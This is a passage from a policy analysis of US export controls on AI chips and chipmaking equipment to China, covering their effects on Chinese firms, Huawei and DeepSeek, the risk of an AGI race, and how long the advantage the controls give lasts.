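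Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to estimate that a listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, though it did not drive companies out of business. These losses make it harder to interpret several other studies, which found that listed companies became more research-intensive. Research intensity is usually research spending divided by revenue, so a company that lost 58% of its revenue and halved its research budget would still appear about a fifth more research-intensive.

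*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) matched 732 Chinese organisations on American control lists with records of which companies supply which. Listed companies lost American suppliers but found enough new Chinese ones that their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Suppliers from other countries also earned more revenue after their Chinese customers were listed. The supplier counts show that Chinese buyers replaced lost suppliers quickly, but not whether the new ones were as good.

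American suppliers did not adapt as well. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024) reports that they ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers, including many that were not on any list, and did not find new customers elsewhere to replace them. Their shares lost $130 billion in value. However, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation.

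Chinese companies would not necessarily take most of the business that American companies lose. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) models a complete end to American chip sales to China. In the model, American companies lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, of which mainland Chinese companies gain only $9 billion. Companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan gain far more. But the model covers all kinds of chips, most of which have several foreign suppliers. Chinese buyers of the best AI chips have few foreign alternatives to Nvidia, so a larger share of those lost sales is likely to go to Huawei.

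### What Chinese factories can make

Engineers describe a manufacturing process by its "node", such as 7 nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors fit on each chip. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. China has never been able to buy one. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have to print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error. CSIS judges that the equipment controls have effectively kept Chinese production from advancing beyond 7 nm.

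Estimates of how many AI chips China makes have risen fast. AI Frontiers cites Commerce Secretary Lutnick's testimony that Huawei would produce only 200,000 in 2025. A year later, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) calculated in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred DUV machines could print millions of high-end dies that year. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The number of finished chips would be much smaller, because Huawei's 910C uses two dies, some dies are defective, and the good ones still need memory. Even millions of dies would be compatible with Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

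Huawei's earlier sales also overstate what Chinese factories could make. Until 2024, a shell company illegally obtained more than two million dies for Huawei from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. In mid-2025, AI Frontiers still described this as a larger source than China's own factories.

ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report, quotes Huawei's Eric Xu as saying that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. That is easier when two governments restrict Nvidia. In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The chip will go on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer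 to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

SMIC's monthly capacity has grown by about 10% in a year, to 1.12 million wafers (in eight-inch equivalents) by September 2026, according to Tao. This figure covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In 2025 most of this memory in Huawei's AI chips came from abroad, either bought or smuggled. China's main memory maker, CXMT, can't buy EUV machines or some other advanced tools. Huawei has since developed its own memory, but it may still struggle to make enough of it.

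Lithography is the hardest part to replace. According to CSIS, a secret laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an EUV prototype with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. But a factory needs machines that print accurately all day for years, and those are much harder to build than one prototype. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) says the shortage of advanced lithography is unlikely to end soon.

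### DeepSeek's work on Huawei's chips

Software has improved faster than manufacturing. Engineers used to write the programs that run large models mainly for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei had to adapt them afterwards, with slow results (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for the public on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes improvements to computing and memory use, which any company with Ascend chips can now copy.

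According to DeepSeek's own figures, reported in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the median user waits 0.28 seconds for an answer to begin and then receives about 138 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can read. The average request contains about 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek has already processed 97% of that text for earlier requests and stored the results, so the chips have to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. An agent that keeps returning to the same files would benefit from this, but a service that processes a new document for every user would be slower.

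The controls are probably part of the reason for this work. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get enough of elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies engineers and demanding models that Huawei lacks. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. If DeepSeek could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted, it would have had much less reason to assign its engineers to this work. Beijing's pressure to use Chinese chips is the other likely cause, and it might eventually have pushed DeepSeek in the same direction without the controls.

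So far this success is in inference. For training, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia when its attempt on Huawei chips failed in 2025.

### Would selling more chips have slowed China down?

People who favour selling chips to keep China dependent expect Chinese companies to choose Nvidia over Huawei when they can, and the companies do seem to prefer Nvidia. AI Frontiers cites reports that China legally imported around a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024, several times as many as Huawei was expected to make the next year. Chinese companies still wanted H200s in November 2026, when Beijing was keeping most of the chips out (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import* (2026)).

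Beijing had taken the same approach to the H20. After the United States allowed sales again in August 2025, official Chinese guidance and state media warned companies not to rely on American chips, according to FDD. With the H200, the Chinese government told companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports. FDD concludes that Beijing will never let Washington use chip sales to make China dependent on American chips.

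The two episodes are good evidence that selling China more chips now would do little to slow its push for self-reliance, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without any controls. Beijing refused the H200 after eight years of American restrictions. If it had never seen the United States cut off ZTE, it might have let Chinese companies buy more.

Huawei admits that it can't meet demand, so H200s would take little business from it for now. Beijing's restrictions therefore leave Chinese companies with less computing power without giving Huawei more sales this year. The likely benefit comes later, because a chip factory takes years to build and investors are more willing to pay for one if they know that Nvidia won't take its customers.

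### Banning chips and banning the machines that make them

The chip bans and the equipment bans push Huawei's output in opposite directions, though people debating self-reliance often treat them as one policy. The chip bans mainly increase demand by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, while the equipment bans mainly restrict supply by limiting how many advanced chips SMIC can make and how good those chips are.

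If the United States had banned AI chip sales to China but let it buy any chipmaking machine it wanted, Huawei would have had guaranteed customers and SMIC the means to supply them. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC would probably have bought many more, and might have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Chip bans alone could therefore have sped up China's drive for its own chips, as their critics fear.

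With both kinds of ban in force, extra demand can't raise output much in the short run, because Huawei is already short of chips to sell. The demand does raise Huawei's prices and profits, attract investment and get companies such as DeepSeek to write software for its chips. These gains help China, and they will matter more if its factories overcome their shortage of advanced machines.

As a side effect, the equipment bans give Chinese toolmakers a guaranteed market, just as the chip bans do for Huawei. But China would also have learned a great deal from unrestricted sales. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers trained Chinese factories to use their machines, and industry sources told CSIS that some did research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. American companies could also sell parts and advice to competing Chinese toolmakers. Those toolmakers lost that help under the bans, which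 may be why they have advanced mostly in simpler machines.

On this evidence, the controls have probably led Chinese companies to adopt domestic AI chips sooner and to write better software for them. They have probably also left China with fewer advanced chips of its own than it could have made with free access to foreign chipmaking machines. The second effect depends on how well governments enforce the equipment bans, and so far they have left large gaps. China built its fleet of DUV machines mostly through legal purchases, and foreign companies still service many of them. Fedasiuk and Torres want a country-wide presumption of denial for such machines and limits on servicing those already in China. James Sanders, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that strengthening the equipment controls was the most important step the United States could take to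 keep China's AI chip industry from overtaking the American one.

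## Whether the controls push Beijing toward an AGI race

A country can want its own chips without wanting to be first to AGI. Beijing would have good reason to support Huawei even if it needed chips only for hospitals and factories, because Washington could cut off its other supplies. Some critics of the controls make the more serious charge that American efforts to win a race to AGI give China a reason to enter one. If they are right, imposing controls out of fear that China will race toward AGI helps create that race.

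### How withholding chips could start a race

Washington gives up billions of dollars in sales to keep AI chips from China, while prominent Americans say that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the US government agrees and wants AGI for itself. They would then have to treat AGI as a matter of national security even if they doubted it was close, because being wrong could be disastrous. They might move chips from commercial services to one or two laboratories, and American officials would take this as proof that China had been racing all along.

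A mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review calls the arms race a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and describes how it might end. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves AI data centres and tracks the country's compute. If it believed that only one or two companies mattered, it could steer the best chips to them, and the US Commerce Department could do the same for American companies. Each government might then consider cyberattacks or even military strikes on the other's data centres. If Beijing thought the American companies were about to reach AGI, it might also act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips.

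According to the essay, this had not gone far in Beijing, where officials knew about the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. The essay is therefore more useful as a warning that this could happen than as evidence that it has.

BIS does not cite AGI as a reason for the controls, so Beijing would have had to learn of that motive elsewhere, for instance from Treasury Secretary Bessent's public remarks. If such remarks are causing alarm in Beijing, American officials could reduce it by changing what they say, without lifting any controls. But Chinese leaders may pay more attention to which chips Washington withholds than to its stated reasons, and a ban on an inference chip such as the H20 is hard to explain as a narrow military measure.

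### What Chinese officials object to

China's foreign and commerce ministries did not mention AGI when they objected to the November 2026 rule, even though its title, which mentions "American super intelligence technology", gave them an obvious chance to accuse Washington of trying to monopolise AGI. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and complained that the United States was suppressing China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry objected to the disruption of chip supply chains and said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed.

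Chinese officials could explain the rule in other ways. Washington had already told them that "super intelligence" was its new name for AI in general. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official quoted by AsiaOne, linked the tightening to the scandal around Jensen Huang, which had damaged the case for selling chips to China.

When commentators in China talk about an AI race, they often mean a contest for partners and influence rather than a race to AGI. In July, according to Asia Times, state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared China was pulling ahead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. *Qiushi* came closer to the critics' argument in its November article on the intelligence explosion because it also objected to export controls, but it did not say the controls had forced China to race.

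This silence is only weak evidence against the critics. Chinese diplomats can win more sympathy abroad by complaining about trade, and an open threat to race for AGI would strengthen the American case for withholding chips. Still, the critics have so far supported their claim about Chinese leaders' thinking mostly by considering how a reasonable person in their position might think.

### How a shortage of chips could hold China back

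The controls could also steer China away from an AGI race. In Brookings' commentary on China's multiple AI races, Kyle Chan writes that China's focus on efficiency and applications is "partly driven by necessity". With fewer chips and less money, Chinese companies can hardly compete on the size of their data centres. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that American laboratories also work on efficiency, but that it is much more central to Chinese research, largely because Chinese laboratories have no choice.

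Zilan Qian thinks the chip shortage may help explain why Chinese researchers expect to reach AGI through robots. In a passage that Thompson quotes, she writes that China sees the future of AI "through its manufacturing strength and chip shortage", while Americans see it through their plentiful chips. Qian adds that this makes it hard for each country to recognise what the other is building.

If Chan and Qian are right, China's restraint results partly from the controls. In that case, its restraint isn't a sufficient reason to lift them, because China might become less restrained once it had the chips.

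However, the chip shortage explains the companies' behaviour better than the government's. Chan points out that China's 2017 national AI plan was already about putting AI into manufacturing, health care and government services, five years before the first chip rule. Beijing has also refused to let in most H200s, which suggests that a lack of chips isn't the only thing keeping it from racing. DeepSeek's founder, by contrast, already wants AGI, so more chips would probably change what DeepSeek builds sooner than they would change Beijing's plans.

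The controls could make China want AGI more while making it less able to pursue it. Suppose, for illustration, that China has 3 million AI chips under the controls and would have 9 million without them. If a tenth of the chips go toward AGI in both cases, the controls cut that effort from 900,000 chips to 300,000. But if the controls alarm Beijing into raising the share to three-tenths, the effort returns to 900,000 chips, and if the share rises any further, the controls will have increased the effort.

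A determined government could raise the share that far, but only 2.1 million chips would remain for everything else, compared with 8.1 million if the controls had never existed. A government that mainly wants to apply AI therefore has a strong reason not to race unless it is very frightened.

### What the order of events shows

The record from 2022 to 2026 does not fit well with the idea that the controls pushed Beijing toward AGI. If they had, Beijing's interest in AGI should have grown after Washington tightened them.

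| Period | American chip policy | Other possible causes | Chinese interest in AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | First controls, then stricter thresholds | ChatGPT | Brief mention at a Politburo session |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | More controls; H20 sales stopped, then allowed | DeepSeek's R1 | AI+ plan apparently omits AGI |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | H200 sales allowed | Huge American spending plans | Alibaba's chief executive aims for superintelligence; Five-Year Plan will "explore" AGI |
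| April to November 2026 | New rule on overseas data centres | Claude Mythos Preview; AI solves major mathematics problems | DeepSeek's founder calls AGI its main line of work; *Qiushi* warns of an intelligence explosion |

Beijing wrote its AI+ plan after nearly three years of tightening export controls, but still focused it on applications. The clause on AGI in the Five-Year Plan came two months after Washington eased its policy on the H200. This timing is the opposite of what a simple version of the critics' claim implies, but it doesn't refute the claim, because officials spend a long time drafting such plans and may have been reacting to earlier rules.

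*Qiushi* published its warning on 16 November 2026, the same day BIS released the rule on overseas data centres, so the article is very unlikely to have been a response to that rule. Its complaint about export controls suggests, though, that its author had earlier controls in mind.

Events outside chip policy explain much of China's interest in AGI at least as well as the controls do. The Politburo mentioned AGI after the first chip rule, but also after ChatGPT had made the subject famous worldwide. DeepSeek's R1 then gave Chinese leaders some reason to think a Chinese company could compete at the frontier. That prospect could encourage racing more than fear does, since a government is unlikely to join a race it expects to lose badly.

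American progress probably influenced Chinese developers strongly in 2026. Chow reported in June that they were trying to close the gap as Anthropic said its Mythos model was getting closer to recursive self-improvement. Chinese interest in self-improvement was not just a reaction to Mythos, because Xiaomi's Luo Fuli made her prediction about "self-evolution" a month before Anthropic gave its partners the model. In November Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). An engineer can reach that view by watching what models can do, regardless of export policy.

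The timing, too, only partly supports the scarcity argument. Efficient design became more important to Chinese laboratories while chips were scarce, but American companies also far outspent them in those years, so Chinese companies might have economised even if they could have bought any chip they wanted.

None of this can show what Beijing would have done without the controls. Washington changed its policy only a few times, often within months of a major advance in AI, and there is no comparison case in which China kept buying chips freely. Chinese internal papers would be better evidence, particularly if they cited American statements about AGI as a reason to give one laboratory more chips. An order to concentrate chips soon after a new control would also be suggestive, especially if no American or Chinese breakthrough had come just before the order.

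### Talks on AI risk while the controls tightened

Critics also say the controls make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on AI risk. The Cairo Review argues that no set of safety rules can work worldwide without China, and that the controls block progress toward such rules. For example, it says that blacklisting Chinese AI organisations complicates their attendance at international conferences.

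The leaders nevertheless made several commitments on AI in 2026. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president in nearly nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the meeting made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) notes that the two sides discussed guardrails but signed nothing.

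Trump and Xi achieved more in Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

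BIS then released the November rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the hour-long meeting went ahead. jacquesthibs quotes Trump as saying the next day that the two leaders had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work.

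These meetings show that Washington can tighten chip controls without ending talks on AI risk. They are weaker evidence that the controls do no harm, because neither government gave up much to make the commitments. An incident channel does not limit what either country can build, and commanders have their own reasons to want people in charge of major operations. The two countries have not agreed to limit the training of powerful models or to inspect each other's data centres, which would require much more trust.

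Chip controls could be an obstacle to an agreement to limit AI training. Inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each country had and where they were. Licensed sales leave records, but companies that use smuggled chips have a strong reason to hide those chips. If Chinese companies are behind, their government may also suspect that a limit on training is meant to keep them behind.

But even without the controls, the United States and China might not have agreed on strict limits on AI. In September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

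### Trading chips for restraint

Some supporters of the controls see chips as a way to get such an agreement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in a 2024 essay that democracies use chip controls to gain a clear lead in AI and then offer to share its benefits. He argued that their rivals would eventually prefer accepting the offer to competing with a stronger coalition. The Cairo Review quotes this plan and predicts a "rude awakening" for its supporters, because neither the United States nor China would let the other reach AGI first without responding.

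Yet the Cairo Review essay suggests reducing controls on chips for inference as a confidence-building measure, so it also treats chips as something to offer China. Its disagreement with Amodei is mainly about timing. Amodei would build a lead before bargaining, while the essay proposes easing some controls before a race takes hold.

Any such bargain requires Beijing to want what Washington offers. H200s are a poor inducement while Beijing refuses most of them. Access to overseas data centres might be a better one, since the November rule threatens to cut it off. Washington could, for example, license data centres to serve Chinese laboratories that agreed to common safety tests. It could also withdraw access if a laboratory broke its promise, which it can't do with chips already sold.

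Beijing has not publicly offered restraint in exchange for chips, and the pledges it made in 2026 don't appear to have been part of such a deal. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the agreement on military decisions. If China mainly wants to apply AI, it would give up little by promising not to race for AGI. American negotiators should concede little in return unless they can check that China is keeping the promise, because it would matter most if Beijing later changed its mind.

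## How long the advantage lasts and what the time is worth

Chips give American negotiators leverage only while China can't get enough of them elsewhere, and few supporters of the controls expect that to last forever. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* defends the controls but concludes that they can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. The value of the controls therefore depends on how much time they gain and how the United States uses it.

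### Why controls lose force

*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) describes a feedback loop: whenever Washington cuts a country off from something, that country and others that fear the same treatment look for ways to do without it. In this sense, the controls lose value over time.

How fast the value falls depends largely on how hard the product is to replace. The United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China in January 2020, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to start producing. Advanced chips are more like rare earths than masks, because a competitor to Nvidia needs factories and machines that take years to build.

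Substitutes can also come from American allies. Three weeks after the first chip rule, Sheehan (2022) warned in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that foreign toolmakers might redesign their machines without American parts, which would put the machines beyond the reach of American law. He cited satellites as a precedent. After Washington restricted their export, the American share of global satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% a decade later, though foreign competition might have reduced it anyway.

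A country that expects a ban can stockpile chips, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper on governing advanced AI, argues that the best chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones make them outdated within years or even months. This is a serious problem for a laboratory training the most capable models, but less of one for a bank, which can keep using old chips to answer customers' questions. Stockpiles are therefore more useful to a country that mainly wants to apply AI.

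Evasion improves with practice too. Fishman mentions that a prestigious Russian university now offers a master's degree in avoiding sanctions. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes continued chip smuggling mainly to the lack of a good way to track chips in large numbers. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to check that AI chips stay where they are allowed to be.

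More efficient algorithms weaken a control meant to deny China a particular ability, such as finding software flaws, more than they weaken a control meant to keep China behind the United States. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an "access effect" from a "performance effect". Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for any given result. A laboratory with half the leader's compute can now do what the leader could do before (the access effect), but the leader can use the same method to do something better (the performance effect).

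By tightening the controls in stages, Washington has made it easier for China to adapt. Fishman thinks this is rarely wise, because the target adjusts between steps. After the first rule, Chinese companies could buy the A800 for a year and rent better chips abroad for four years.

### Whether the gap can widen instead

Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke* that chip controls are unusually durable. When China restricts rare earths, prices rise and investors pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, so the next restriction is much less effective. But each new generation of Nvidia chips renews the American advantage, so the controls will cover a better chip by the time China can make today's best one.

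According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even if Huawei doubled its output to 4 million AI chips in 2027, the compute it produced would fall from about 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia would also be making more and far better chips. Chinese factories also have higher costs. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's.

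McGuire's forecast relies on company roadmaps, and Huawei has since brought its next chip forward. Chinese chips had previously been catching up. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. The memory bandwidth of Chinese chips was growing by 24% a year, against 13% for others, and they suggested that the two could be equal within a generation. That seems optimistic, because Huawei's 910C had 40% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200, and at those growth rates Chinese chips would need about ten years to catch up. Blablová and Rahman still expected China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

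Camba's argument has held up less well on two other points. Camba judged smuggling too small to make up for the shortage, citing a median estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024, but later estimates of the total are much higher. Camba also expected Chinese purchases of permitted chips to help pay for the next generation of American chips, but Beijing has refused most of the H200s on offer.

The controls can become less useful over time even while the gap between American and Chinese compute widens. If China's compute doubles while America's triples, China falls further behind but can still run twice as many services as before. The gap matters if the worry is a race to AGI, or which country finds software flaws first. But a Chinese hospital that uses AI to read scans just needs enough chips for that work, however many the United States has. McGuire's figures therefore support the case for using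 controls to keep China behind at the frontier more than the case for using them to slow its everyday use of AI.

### How soon chip and equipment controls take effect

A chip ban can affect new models within one to two and a half years. A company usually needs six to twelve months to buy and install chips, then another six to eighteen to develop a model on them. The effect on services comes sooner, because a company can use new chips to serve customers as soon as it has installed them.

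Equipment bans generally take longer to have an effect, since a factory can keep using the machines it already has. The Dutch block on EUV machines in 2019, for example, didn't clearly hold SMIC back until about 2023. With a similar lag, a ban that began now on another kind of machine would affect chip output around 2030 and AI models a year or two later. Bans on servicing work faster. Sheehan points out that many chipmaking machines need maintenance every couple of days, so the 2022 rule that stopped Americans from providing it caused trouble at once.

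A new equipment ban would therefore have almost no effect on a race that ended in 2028, but it could matter a great deal in the 2030s, when a chip ban might have become much less effective.

Sheehan expected the 2022 controls to be devastating for one to three years. He expected the effects to still be deep after four to ten years, though China would probably be finding other sources of tools by then, and he thought the effects beyond ten years were very uncertain. His short-term forecast was too strong for AI, because Chinese companies kept buying, renting or smuggling Nvidia chips. It was more accurate for chipmaking, where China still lacks the best machines.

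### Turning a shortage into a delay

A simple formula shows how much time a shortage of chips costs. Suppose controls cut a country's compute by a factor of *k*, and its compute grows by a factor of *g* each year with or without them. The country then reaches any given level of compute later than it otherwise would, by

delay in years = ln *k* / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the controls cut compute to a quarter (*k* = 4) and it triples every year (*g* = 3), the delay is about 15 months. After one year the country has gone from a quarter of the original level to three-quarters, and it makes up the rest in about three more months. If the controls only halve its compute, the delay is about 8 months.

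The faster a country's compute grows, the less a shortage delays it. McGuire reports that the compute used in leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a country would make up a fourfold cut in just under a year, but if its compute only doubled annually, it would need two years. Better algorithms shorten the delay further. With compute tripling each year, the delay would be 15 months, but it would fall to less than eight if better algorithms made that growth equivalent to a ninefold increase, as in the earlier example of a fast follower.

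The formula assumes that, under controls, the country always has the same fraction of the compute it would have had without them. That would be wrong if controls made its own chip industry grow faster. In a hypothetical example, without controls, a country makes 20 units of compute in the first year and imports 80. Its own output grows only 50% a year because most customers prefer foreign chips. Under controls, it imports nothing, but its output doubles every year.

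| Years after the start | New supply with controls | Without controls, imports flat | Without controls, imports growing 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| 2 | 80 | 125 | 225 |
| 3 | 160 | 148 | 338 |
| 4 | 320 | 181 | 506 |
| 5 | 640 | 232 | 759 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 308 | 1,139 |

If imports would have stayed flat, annual supply under the controls overtakes supply without them during the third year. If imports would have grown 1.5-fold a year, overtaking takes about 5.6 years. The second assumption is more realistic for AI chips, since Nvidia's keep improving. The table counts only each year's new supply. If every chip supplied since the start is still in use, the controlled country's total doesn't exceed what it would have had without controls until year 5 with flat imports or year 7 with growing ones.

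The result depends heavily on the doubling. If the country's output grew only 1.5-fold a year under the controls too, it would never catch up. The equipment bans slow that growth, which helps the chip controls stay useful for longer.

### What could happen in the time gained

A delay is exceptionally valuable if something decisive happens while it lasts, and the usual candidate is AGI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the controls could give the United States a strategic advantage if transformative AI arrives within two or three years, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted. If it takes a decade, China may by then make enough chips of its own, a possibility raised by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. In the invented example, the controlled country would have much less new compute than it would have had without the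 controls if AGI arrived in year 2, but more if it arrived in year 6.

Harithas expects the reverse because he thinks China will run short only once a single model needs millions of chips. Suppose the compute for a leading model grows 4.2-fold a year while a country's yearly supply doubles. If training a leading model takes 5% of that supply today, it would take about 97% in four years. Harithas is right if the most capable models keep needing steeply more compute, but if the requirement levels off, China's position will improve as its supply grows.

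Even a lead at the right moment may be worth little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI advantages last months, so making sacrifices to gain one is rational only if a year of superiority would bring decisive benefits, such as securing critical infrastructure or setting dominant standards. If a rival gets the same dangerous capabilities a few months later, the leader has gained very little.

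A short delay could also be worthwhile if it led to lasting market dominance, with foreign customers choosing American AI during those months and then staying with it. But Chinese models have so far continued to spread abroad despite the shortage.

If nothing decisive happens, the controls are worth keeping only while their yearly benefits outweigh their harms. The United States gets slower Chinese military use of AI and less competition for American cloud companies, but it accepts lost sales, Chinese retaliation and friction with allies. This yearly comparison matters more if China is focused on applications, because a factory that adopts AI a year late can usually still adopt it. The benefit shrinks as China finds substitutes, while some of the harms outlast the controls, since customers who have moved to Huawei may never return to Nvidia.

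That is a reason to keep revising the controls. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a reported plan to allow sales of chips about 18 months behind the state of the art, so the limit would rise as American chips improved. Critics of such sales point out that old American chips can still be better than anything China makes. An age limit doesn't restrict quantity, so the United States would also have to cap total sales if it wanted to protect its lead in compute.

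### Using the leverage early or holding it back

In a crisis over Taiwan, Washington might want to threaten a chip ban to prevent a war, but it can't threaten to withhold chips it already withholds. CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) calls the ability to deny China chips "a powerful advantage whose value is growing exponentially" and recommends keeping China dependent until the United States needs to use that leverage. ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023) similarly warns that pushing China towards self-sufficiency gives up leverage that could help in responding to armed aggression.

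In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) reply that nobody can know when this leverage will be greatest, because China hides its progress, researchers are looking for methods that need less compute, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. Later events supported the last two points. DeepSeek became known for doing more with fewer chips, and renting became China's largest source of compute.

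Sheehan explains how the Biden administration tried to avoid the choice. Before October 2022, Chinese chip designers could use Taiwanese factories, and Chinese factories could buy foreign machines, so they had little reason to help each other improve. A chip ban alone would have given them a reason. The administration therefore also cut off machine parts and American expertise, betting that these losses would outweigh whatever Chinese companies gained by cooperating.

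Fishman thinks the right timing depends on the goal. To deter an invasion, the United States should build up China's dependence and hold the threat of restrictions in reserve. To make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should restrict technology well before a war, because economic attrition does little once fighting has begun unless the war is long.

In the invented example, suppose Washington lets imports grow and then cuts them off just before year 4. The country's new supply that year falls from 506 units to about 101, an 80% loss that its government would have good reason to fear. But the country keeps the chips it has already bought, so its total compute falls by only 31%, to about 914 units. With controls in force from the start, the total would have been 620. Waiting therefore makes Washington's threat stronger, but if the threat fails, its opponent has more compute than it would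 have had under early controls.

Washington has largely lost the option of making China more dependent on American chips now that Beijing is keeping out most H200s. It could still hold some measures in reserve, such as a ban on foreign servicing of older chipmaking machines. The controls may affect Beijing's thinking about Taiwan in another way. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that as China relies less on Taiwanese chips, its leaders might conclude that a war would hurt the American economy more than their own.

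### How the United States could use the time

RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that controls work only if they slow China significantly while the United States strengthens its own technological lead, and that current policy falls short on both. Proposals for using the time that controls gain differ greatly in how much time they need.

Safety research is the hardest use of the time to plan for. A secure lead over China would let the United States slow down for safety, as Sullivan and Feldman suggest, but an American company would still have little room to slow down if another American company were only a month behind. The government would have to persuade or require all the companies to slow down together.

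Building defences takes less time and less agreement. A few months can be enough for software makers to repair flaws that a new model has found. That time is useful whether China wants AGI or only better tools for its existing hackers.

New chip factories take far longer to build than a 15-month delay allows. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and needed about five years to start production there. Steinfeld (2025) describes how the Biden administration combined the controls with the CHIPS Act, which provided more than $52 billion, and made domestic chipmaking a priority. American factories would still be valuable in a Taiwan crisis, regardless of how much compute China had.

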